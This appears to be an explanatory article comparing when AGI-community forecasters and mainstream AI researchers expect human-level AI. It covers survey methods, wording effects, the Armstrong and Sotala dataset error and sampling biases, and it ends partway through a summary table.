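# The timeline gap between AGI-community forecasters and mainstream AI researchers

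## Who is compared, and what they are asked

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at nearly all work vary a good deal depending on who makes them. People who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for such AI, tend to give earlier years than AI researchers in general, as do people in communities worried about AGI.

Two surveys from the first half of 2026 give a rough idea of the gap. In February, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival, gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Their median answer in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was 2033. In April and May, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of specialists that the Forecasting Research Institute runs and surveys every month, also answered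 a question about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert's year was 2050.

The gap is 17 years. Some of it may not reflect disagreement, because the two groups answered different questions and most of LEAP's experts are not AI researchers.

### The groups

AGI researchers are people whose stated aim is to build or understand general intelligence in machines. The label once referred to a small field with its own conferences, but it now fits many of the staff at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which name AGI as their goal. The AGI community is a broader group with no agreed boundary. It includes these researchers, people who attend AGI or existential-risk meetings, and people who follow AGI forecasting closely. One commenter on the Summit survey guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking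 about AI safety, and another listed several camps with distinct views, including academic machine learning.

Mainstream AI researchers are those surveyed because they publish at general AI venues, whatever they think about AGI. The main source on them is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In 2023, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

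Futurists write or consult about long-run technological change in general, and only some of them know AI well. They appear more often in collections of published predictions than in surveys.

LEAP selects superforecasters by their track record. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they must either have ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or have been highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Questions on both are mostly about geopolitics, so a good record there is evidence of care with probabilities, but somewhat weaker evidence of skill at predicting when a technology that may be decades away will arrive.

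The public is everyone else, and LEAP surveys about a thousand of them as a comparison group.

These groups overlap, which makes them harder to compare. A researcher at OpenAI who publishes at NeurIPS, the largest of the six ESPAI venues, is both an AGI researcher and a mainstream one. AI Impacts gives a rough upper limit for one part of this overlap, the AI safety community. It probably makes up no more than a tenth of the sample, since only 10.3% of ESPAI respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. That limit does not cover people who build AGI without worrying much about it, who may well differ from their academic colleagues too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found those in universities more sceptical of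 explosive growth than those in the frontier laboratories. A survey that samples by publication counts both groups as "AI researchers".

"Expert" is an even broader category. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists or research staff at policy think tanks. The 2050 figure in the opening pair therefore reflects the views of a mixed group of informed people, only a minority of them AI researchers.

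### From many beliefs to one year

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. People usually quote it as a single year, the one by which the forecaster puts the probability at 50%, but the full forecast is a probability distribution. For example, someone might give AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Her timeline would be quoted as "2045", though she takes arrival by 2030 seriously and sees a 10% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2100.

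A survey of many such people has to reduce their distributions to a single year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) divides this into two steps, each of which involves a choice.

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers first turn these into a curve by fitting a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and rises towards 100%, with one parameter for its shape and another for its scale. Two parameters usually cannot fit three points exactly, so the curve only approximates the respondent's answers. Because the curve always approaches 100%, this method also assumes that every respondent expects the milestone to arrive eventually, whether or not they do.

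The second step is to combine the curves. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, take the mean. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to arrival within t years, the pooled curve is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. The Summit survey took a shorter road: its organisers asked each person for a 50% year and reported the median of the answers.

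The two methods can give different results even for the same people. For example, three forecasters might have 50% points 10, 20 and 60 years ahead, which gives a median of 20. If they put the chance of arrival within 20 years at 80%, 50% and 5%, the average is 45%, and the pooled curve crosses 50% somewhat after year 20. If the third forecaster instead gives 30% for the first 20 years but keeps the same 50% point, the average rises to 53% and the pooled curve crosses 50% before year 20, while the median stays at 20.

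Adamczewski reworked the ESPAI data using the median instead of the mean, and curves that pass through every answer exactly. The choice of curve made little difference. He said he was unsure whether to use the mean or the median, but settled on the median because it gives the same result whether you find the year when the median probability reaches 50% or take the median of everyone's 50% years. He also merged two ESPAI questions that earlier analyses had kept apart. By his figures, which Grilo (2025) quotes at length in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048. A single year summarizes such varied opinions poorly, and Adamczewski advises giving at least two points on the curve.

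### How far the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the fourth ESPAI round, run in 2024, under the words "sooner than we thought". The 2023 figures that follow are therefore out of date, and their forecast dates are probably later than those the same population would give now. They are still very useful for showing how answers depend on the question. The 2023 organisers gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of one large sample. These groups are the same on average, so when their answers differ, the cause has to be the questions.

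One version concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerned full automation of labor (FAOL), which exists when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both included instructions to consider what is feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

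On a plain reading these are close to the same event. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The answers, by the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50%, look like this:

| Survey round | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the HLMI and FAOL forecasts were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they point to a couple of differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs, such as surgeon, may well make full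 automation seem further off than a phrase like "every task" does. People may also take "task" to mean something small and well specified, but neither idea easily explains a gap this large.

The 2116 figure should also be read cautiously. Half the respondents gave probabilities for set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them an estimate 93 years away comes entirely from the tail of the fitted curve. The figure supports little more than "much later than HLMI, and possibly not this century".

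The second wording effect is smaller and more consistent. In the format AI Impacts calls "fixed-probabilities", respondents are given a probability, such as 50%, and name a year. In the "fixed-years" format, they are given a year and name a probability. Logically, the two formats should produce the same curve. But in 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The headline figure of 2047, or 24 years away, combines the two halves of the sample. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

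The organisers derived a third estimate by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then projecting the rest at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years.

Whether respondents understand what they are forecasting also matters. LEAP's organisers asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert said 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the first report wrongly presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected the wording after critics objected.

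### A rule for fair comparison

A gap between two groups' forecasts counts as a difference of opinion only to the extent that it exceeds what differences in definition, question format, averaging method and survey date would produce by themselves.

The Summit survey illustrates the rule. Its median was 2033, which appears to be 83 years earlier than ESPAI's FAOL figure and 14 years earlier than its HLMI headline of 2047. But the Summit organisers asked people to name a year at 50% probability, and ESPAI respondents who did the same gave an answer of 17 years from 2023, or about 2040. That leaves a gap of seven years, so question format accounts for half the apparent gap with HLMI.

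The seven-year gap may partly reflect timing, because the forecasts being compared were made 28 months apart. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year in the previous six. A further shift of half that size would close the gap. Forecasters inside the AGI community have also revised their views quickly. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all came to expect that an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The most bullish of them had previously put even odds on its arriving before 2029. That milestone is not AGI, but if one group's forecast came before such a revision and the other's came after it, the difference between them would reflect the timing as much as any disagreement between the groups.

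The definition of AGI could make the measured gap of seven years too large or too small. The Summit organisers defined AGI as a system able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. That is a lower bar than performing every task, so the easier target may explain some of the gap. But the rest of their wording is almost identical to that of FAOL, for which mainstream researchers gave dates many decades later. They might have answered the Summit question the same way, in which case the true gap would be far larger than seven years. Its size can't be known without asking both groups the same question.

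*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, gives some reason to expect that part of the gap would remain if both groups were asked the same question. It estimates that framing shifts forecasts by ten to 15 years within a single definition, but it also reports substantial disagreement among people who share a definition, similar training, an employer and the same data. That disagreement is between individuals, however, and may not match the divide between the AGI community and mainstream researchers.

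The two surveys in the opening pair are closer in date, about two months apart, and both reported medians, but LEAP's years assume that AGI happens. Its panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Then they gave the year in which they expected this, if it happened at all. The median expert gave 80% for the first part and, for the second, 2050 as the year of 50% probability and 2065 as the year of 75% probability. For a person with those beliefs, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. Without the assumption that AGI happens, her 50% year is therefore around 2057, and the gap with the Summit grows from 17 years to about 24.

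Other features of the question could make the forecast dates earlier or later. LEAP's AGI need only do non-physical work, which is easier than the Summit's version; one Summit respondent said that leaving out physical jobs would bring their own dates forward by one to three years. But LEAP's AGI must also beat the professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A majority of the panel must then agree that it has done so, which could easily take some years. These details seem unlikely to add up to 24 years, but ESPAI's 69-year puzzle is a reason not to trust that intuition too far.

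## Collected public predictions

Some of the oldest evidence for a gap comes from predictions people chose to make in books, articles and interviews. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AGI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for such predictions. They collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

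*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reports two well-known conclusions from the 95 predictions. The first is that people most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The second, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, rests on a spreadsheet error. If expertise made no difference to forecasts, it would matter little which experts one listened to.

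### From statement to date

Very few of the 95 predictions included a probability, so Armstrong read extracts and reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint for a range and the median expert's year for a collection of expert opinions. If someone predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date uncorrected, because the list had few predictions of either kind and roughly equal numbers of each. He had to guess what some phrases meant. For example, a person who said in 2000 that AI would come "within thirty years" might have meant a range, with its midpoint in 2015, or a deadline of 2030.

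In an August 2012 post, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong called some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary", and when he released the spreadsheet he encouraged readers to work out their own dates. The list includes his own 2007 forecast, which put AI in 2207. He explained in *AI timeline prediction data* that he had counted himself as a non-expert and no longer stood by the date.

Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) that they attributed to non-experts. The two histograms looked almost the same, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that both groups were guessing in similar ways. They also mentioned a popular explanation for the clustering, that a date about twenty years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

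### The misread column

While using the same spreadsheet for other work, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that it had no column separating experts from non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she worked out what must have happened.

The spreadsheet had eight columns for how each person had arrived at a prediction, including "causal model", "outside view", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". From the comments in the file, Grace inferred that "expert authority" covered experts who gave their opinion without further reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. On that reading, it did not cover experts who argued from a model.

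The "expert authority" label is on 62 entries and missing from 33, which matches the sizes of the two groups in the 2012 paper. No other column could plausibly have produced those numbers. Sotala thought the groups must have come from this column, and both authors agreed that the finding rested on an error.

So the "expert" group consisted of experts who gave no reasons, plus some non-experts who cited experts. The "non-expert" group contained most of the actual non-experts, plus every expert who had offered an argument. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appear in both groups, depending on how they justified each prediction. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, have entries in the non-expert group, and Brad Darrach, who wrote about a robot for *Life* magazine in 1970, has one in the expert group.

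The labels still track expertise to some extent. People who appear in both groups account for only a little over 10% of the data, and Grace found about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, though she had other doubts about another 30. A very large difference between real experts and non-experts might still have shown up in the comparison, but she judged the link between label and expertise too weak to support the result. The dataset therefore doesn't support the claim that experts predict like non-experts. Grace didn't have time to classify all 95 entries properly and rerun the comparison, so no corrected test has refuted the claim either.

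The other conclusion did not depend on that column. Across both groups, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Sarma and colleagues still cited this pattern in 2026, but warned that the dataset was limited.

Armstrong and Sotala also distrusted forecasters because 15 predictions whose dates had already passed were distributed much like the rest. They inferred that newer predictions probably shared the flaws of the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection problem in this inference. Suppose that predictions made in 1980, 1990 and 2000 were evenly divided between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. By the end of 2010, all three of the 1980 predictions would have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of those failures are ten-year predictions, though only a third of all the predictions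 were. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the full set, and if they don't, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones. However, when AI Impacts compared statements from before and after 2000 directly, they looked fairly similar, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to events in between.

### Sorting the people

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how AI Impacts had already edited the spreadsheet for its own purposes. AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that weren't really about general AI, and survey summaries that the original had listed as single predictions. It added some predictions it knew of, bringing the total to 65, and sorted the people into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else.

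They also dated the statements differently, by "minimum probable year" (minPY), the earliest year from which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" has a minPY of 2045. A remark that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 has a minPY of 3000, even if the speaker expects it within decades. The measure is therefore an upper limit on the year in which the speaker would put the probability at 50%. It can also differ a lot from Armstrong's, since "within about 100 years" has a minPY 100 years away but a midpoint 50 years away.

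The medians below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover statements made since 2000. The two percentage columns come from a replacement analysis that Armstrong supplied for Grace's correction. In it, he counted how many years ahead each prediction was.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median minPY | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
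| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The median prediction from AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. When predictions at the same percentile of each group are compared, the gap is about five years among the earliest predictions and at least 60 among the latest. The main difference is that fewer AGI researchers thought AI was a very long way off, which Armstrong's last column also shows.

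The table also strongly suggests that expertise affects predictions, though the direction of the effect seems to depend on who the non-experts are. Here the "others" predicted much later dates than AI researchers did. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), non-experts expected HLMI several decades sooner than experts did.

### What 41 statements can support

The four groups contain 41 statements in total. The medians for futurists and others are based on six statements each, so a couple of additional people could move either median by decades. The difference in the main comparison, between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, could also be due to chance. Armstrong's percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 predictions by AGI researchers and 6 of 22 by other AI researchers falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The table has only 16 predictions by other AI researchers,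 so he seems to have included some from before 2000. If chance alone had decided which 13 of the 35 predictions fell in that range, AGI researchers would have made seven or more of them about one time in nine.

The dates of the statements could also skew the comparison, because they span at least 12 years. Someone who always expected AI in 30 years would have said 2030 in 2000 and 2042 in 2012. If the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier, their median date would be earlier even if both groups thought AI was equally far away, and AI Impacts says it did not check for this. Armstrong's analysis partly addresses the problem, since it counts years from the date of each statement and still finds AGI researchers more optimistic.

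AI Impacts also sorted people into groups "as best we could" from their apparent research areas and activities, and its editors call the categories ambiguous. An AI researcher who often talks about human-level AI arriving soon may look more like an AGI researcher for that reason. If such cases were common, the sorting would produce part of the gap.

The statements are also less independent than their number suggests. Luke Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the original collection with the Singularity Institute, examined the edited one in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three clusters. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and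 2012. Most of these interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with contacts in machine learning would have found a fairly different set.

One advantage of this concentration is that Kruel asked everyone roughly the same questions at about the same time, which avoids the timing problem. The median prediction was 2031 among the AGI researchers he interviewed and 2062 among the other AI researchers. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that his interviewees did not all interpret the question the same way. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, took "roughly as good as humans" to mean an AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, whatever its capabilities. Nils Nilsson, one of the early AI scientists, took it to mean machines that could do around 80% of human jobs, which could easily arrive decades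 before or after the AI Wang described.

### Predictions that nobody recorded

A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post noted that people who expect AI soon are more likely to think timelines are worth discussing in public. More careful sorting can't fix this problem.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* illustrates how public predictions can skew early with an example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050. Each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it belongs in a description of that year, while the other five have no reason to bring it up. Someone who later collects every prediction in the books will find only five, with a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is around 2050. This skew arises even though none of the authors has written anything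 false.

Collectors can make matters worse by ignoring denials. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The original dataset recorded Kurzweil's yes as a prediction and left out Kapor's no. AI Impacts tried to correct such cases, but its medians still have a milder version of the problem because they can't include statements with no minPY. "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" is one such statement. Another is the claim that AI is impossible, which was a common view in the early decades of computing.

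A poll of researchers in and around AI, published by Donald Michie in 1973, suggests that publication bias can greatly distort collections of public predictions. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a note written on Sotala's behalf, reports that of 63 respondents, 17 expected adult-level AI within 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. Yet all six public statements from before 1980 in AI Impacts' dataset put AI less than 30 years away. The poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, which may have pushed some answers later, but that can't explain the 26 answers of more than 50 years. For more recent statements, AI Impacts compared the dataset with surveys of similar people and estimated that publication bias had an effect of less than a decade.

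An effect of that size would make everyone's timelines look too short, but it would create a gap between groups only if it affected AGI researchers more than others. The opposite seems at least as likely. AGI researchers discuss human-level AI as part of their work, so even those who expect it late have reason to give a date, while a computer vision researcher who expects it in 2120 may never mention it. In AI Impacts' rough matching, the survey median was 11 years later than public statements for mainstream AI researchers, but for AGI researchers it ranged from two years earlier to seven years later. The samples are tiny and Kruel's interviews count on both sides of the comparison, but if anything these figures suggest that the public record understates the gap. Even a complete record could lean early, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, a bias AI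 Impacts discusses in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

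## Surveys of the two communities

Surveys avoid the main weakness of public predictions because they can include people who would never publish a date. Their results still depend on whom the organisers invite and who replies, and surveys of the AGI community have differed from surveys of mainstream researchers in both respects.

### Conference polls, 2006 to 2011

The early polls sampled whoever had come to a conference. In 2006, participants at AI@50, a meeting at Dartmouth College that attracted many prominent AI researchers, voted on when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 50 went to "more than 50 years" and 50 to "never", so only 23 people (19%) thought it could happen by 2056. The organisers didn't publish these results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained some of them for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*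 (2016), which also summarises two polls of people interested in AGI.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel ran the first of these surveys at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on AGI, where they collected 21 non-anonymous paper forms. The dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for an AI that could pass a nine-year-old's school exams, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test and 2045 for one that could do Nobel-quality research. All three are much earlier than most of the Dartmouth votes, though the Dartmouth target, "every other aspect of human intelligence", is also harder.

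In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled the Winter Intelligence Conference, whose audience overlapped significantly with that of AGI-09. This time the forms were anonymous, and 35 people (41%) returned one. Their median year for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, the same year that a sample of the most-cited AI researchers gave in 2013. The date may be later than the one from AGI-09 because of the anonymity, the vaguer milestone or the small samples. An interest in AGI did not reliably go with a short timeline at that point.

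### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 2012 and 2013, is the best evidence from this period because they put the same questions to both communities within about six months. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This was an easier standard to meet than the later ESPAI definition. They left terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of the definition so that respondents wouldn't associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. Each respondent named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming no major disruption to science.

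| Group | Invited | Replied | Median 10% year | Median 50% year | Median 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

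The AGI attendees' 50% year was 2040, ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' 2050. AGI researchers were 18 years earlier than other AI researchers in the public predictions that AI Impacts collected, and 31 years earlier in Kruel's interviews. The gap is smaller in the survey than in the collected predictions almost entirely because the AGI median was 2040 instead of 2033. The mainstream median was nearly the same in both, at 2050 in the survey and 2051 in the collected predictions. The AGI median may be later in the survey because a conference audience includes people who are curious about AGI but haven't made it their career.

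The ten-year gap depends on using the median. The means are almost identical, at 2073 for the AGI attendees and 2072 for the most-cited authors. The mean is a poor summary here because the form accepted any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers can dominate it, but the comparison shows that some AGI attendees were sceptics too. Three of the four medians are round numbers, which suggests that many people were thinking in decades. If so, 2040 and 2050 are adjacent answers. However, Müller and Bostrom left out the seven respondents who answered "never" for the 50% year. If most of those were mainstream researchers, the true gap was somewhat wider.

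The groups disagreed more about what would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median AGI attendee saw a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of its arrival, while the median most-cited author gave 50%. Also, 46% of the AGI attendees but none of the most-cited authors considered whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings in software) among the most promising approaches. However, Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave.

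The survey's best-known figure, its overall median of 2040, is easy to misread as the opinion of AI researchers. About two-thirds of the 170 responses came from events that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted (72 from AGI attendees and 43 from the philosophy conference), where people knew who was asking and were more willing to reply. The two groups selected for their publications or professional standing both gave a median of 2050.

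Some people also refused because they disliked the subject. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether such refusals affected the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited list and urged them by email to respond. Only three did. The two from the most-cited list expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it later. Because the other 25 didn't answer, the check is very weak evidence about people like Dreyfus.

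### Recent samples from the AGI community

By 2026 the AGI community's timelines were much shorter. In the February survey of the Summit on Existential Security, the median year by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance was 2033, seven years away. The AGI attendees' median in 2012 had been 28 years away. Of the 59 summit respondents, 73% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. The middle half of the respondents' 50% years ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045, two years before ESPAI's 2023 headline date for HLMI.

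That is remarkable agreement on a question that divides mainstream researchers. It could come from shared evidence, but an obvious alternative explanation is who was invited. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for their agreement with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. An organiser accepted that the list favoured that cluster, as one would expect at an event on existential risk, but thought the critic overstated the effect of the memos, because attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

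The argument about memos mainly concerned another part of the survey, on which risks deserve more resources. The invitation list matters more for timelines, and the organiser largely accepted the criticism of it. Another commenter explained that the list could skew the dates because people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career in AI safety, and those who worry about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The organisers' write-up warns that the respondents are a self-selected group, though it says this about their estimates of existential risk.

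A larger sample had even shorter timelines. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people, mainly through X and its monthly newsletter, to forecast developments during 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, half of the 421 forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Although 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters thought there was a more than 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

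It is not quite clear which milestone these people thought they were forecasting. Epoch AI gives ESPAI's definition of HLMI and adds that this "seemingly" includes robotics. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, written by co-organisers of the following year's survey, describes the milestone as AI that beats people at every cognitive task. The second definition is easier to meet, which may explain some of the difference from mainstream forecasts.

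Forecasts from the AGI community have sometimes been closer to mainstream ones. Grace and colleagues list several beside their own results. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 2040, when the ESPAI figure for HLMI was 2060. A year later, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2039 and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had 2043, while the ESPAI figure was 2047. These forecasts are only loosely comparable, because some were for AGI and others for "transformative" AI, which changes the economy profoundly without necessarily being general. Taken at face value, the gap fell from 20 years to between four and eight because the mainstream figure moved 13 years closer. By 2025, the Metaculus median had moved to 2031. The size of the gap in any given year may depend a good deal on which side revised its forecast last.

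### A broader panel

LEAP's median expert put AGI in 2050, assuming that it comes before 2100. To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work, be commercially available, and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In a footnote to its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute instead describes AI that beats the top human performance, so it is unclear which standard panelists had in mind.

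Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, explained why LEAP's earlier question about the share of panelists who would choose a scenario did not yield a probability. Someone who expects a share of 30% gives the same answer whether she is barely confident or nearly certain. The AGI question mostly avoids this problem because panelists gave a probability and a year. The remaining problem is that most of the panel may not agree that AGI exists until some time after it arrives.

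That delay would have to be very long to explain the gap between the LEAP and Summit forecasts. The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on the assumption that it comes before 2100, or 20% (0.8 × 0.25) without that assumption. The median Summit attendee gave 50% by 2033. The difference in survey dates probably doesn't explain the gap either. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), three forecasters at the AI Futures Project report that progress in AI coding made them shorten their timelines over the first three months of the year. If the Summit's attendees were reacting to the same news, a poll in April would have produced earlier years than the one in February.

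*Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts in the first three waves, so LEAP's many economists and policy staff probably don't explain its later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2026 wave gives a single AGI figure for all experts, so a split on that question is still possible. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describe the next two waves, which covered other subjects.

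The superforecasters on the panel gave 2047 for AGI, slightly earlier than the experts but much later than the Summit. Like the experts, they put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. The institute had selected them with little regard to their interest in AGI. For a nearer milestone, AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours, their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

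### Who answers ESPAI

ESPAI also depends on volunteers, although it recruits them from a list unrelated to AGI. Grace and colleagues received replies from 15% of the people they reached in 2023. They paid participants $50, sent several reminders and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, hoping to attract people without strong opinions. However, the emails linked to earlier rounds of the survey, so recipients could still learn more about the topic before deciding whether to take part.

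The organisers used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The shortage of highly cited researchers probably did not bias the results much, because citation counts had no significant effect on predicted HLMI dates. The shortage of industry respondents is more worrying for a comparison with the AGI community, which includes the frontier laboratories. Most of the characteristics the organisers checked were unrelated to respondents' answers, but a small group with much shorter timelines could easily go unnoticed in a category as broad as "industry".

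Respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so the low response rate from Asia will have made the headline estimate later, but only slightly. About 39% of those who gave a region had studied in Asia. If they too replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share would be about 46%. Adding the missing seven percentage points would make the headline estimate earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than one year.

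The regional difference is a more useful comparison. It is about as large as the ten-year gap between AGI attendees and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and it separates people who publish at the same conferences. Forecasts from different groups of researchers can evidently differ by a decade for reasons that have nothing to do with working on AGI.

Only 7.6% of ESPAI respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that people with an ideological stake in the future of AI did not respond in large numbers, and it is good evidence. But the low figure is also a real weakness if thinking about the question improves forecasts. The AGI community has the opposite problem, because nearly everyone in it has thought about AGI and many joined because of what they concluded.

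### Which medians can be compared

The table gives the year by which each sample gave a 50% chance. The ESPAI figures come from averaged probability curves, and the others are medians or similar group figures.

| Sample (size) | Date | Milestone | Question format | 50% year | Like for like with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 attendees (21) | 2009 | Nobel-quality research | 50% date | 2045 | None |
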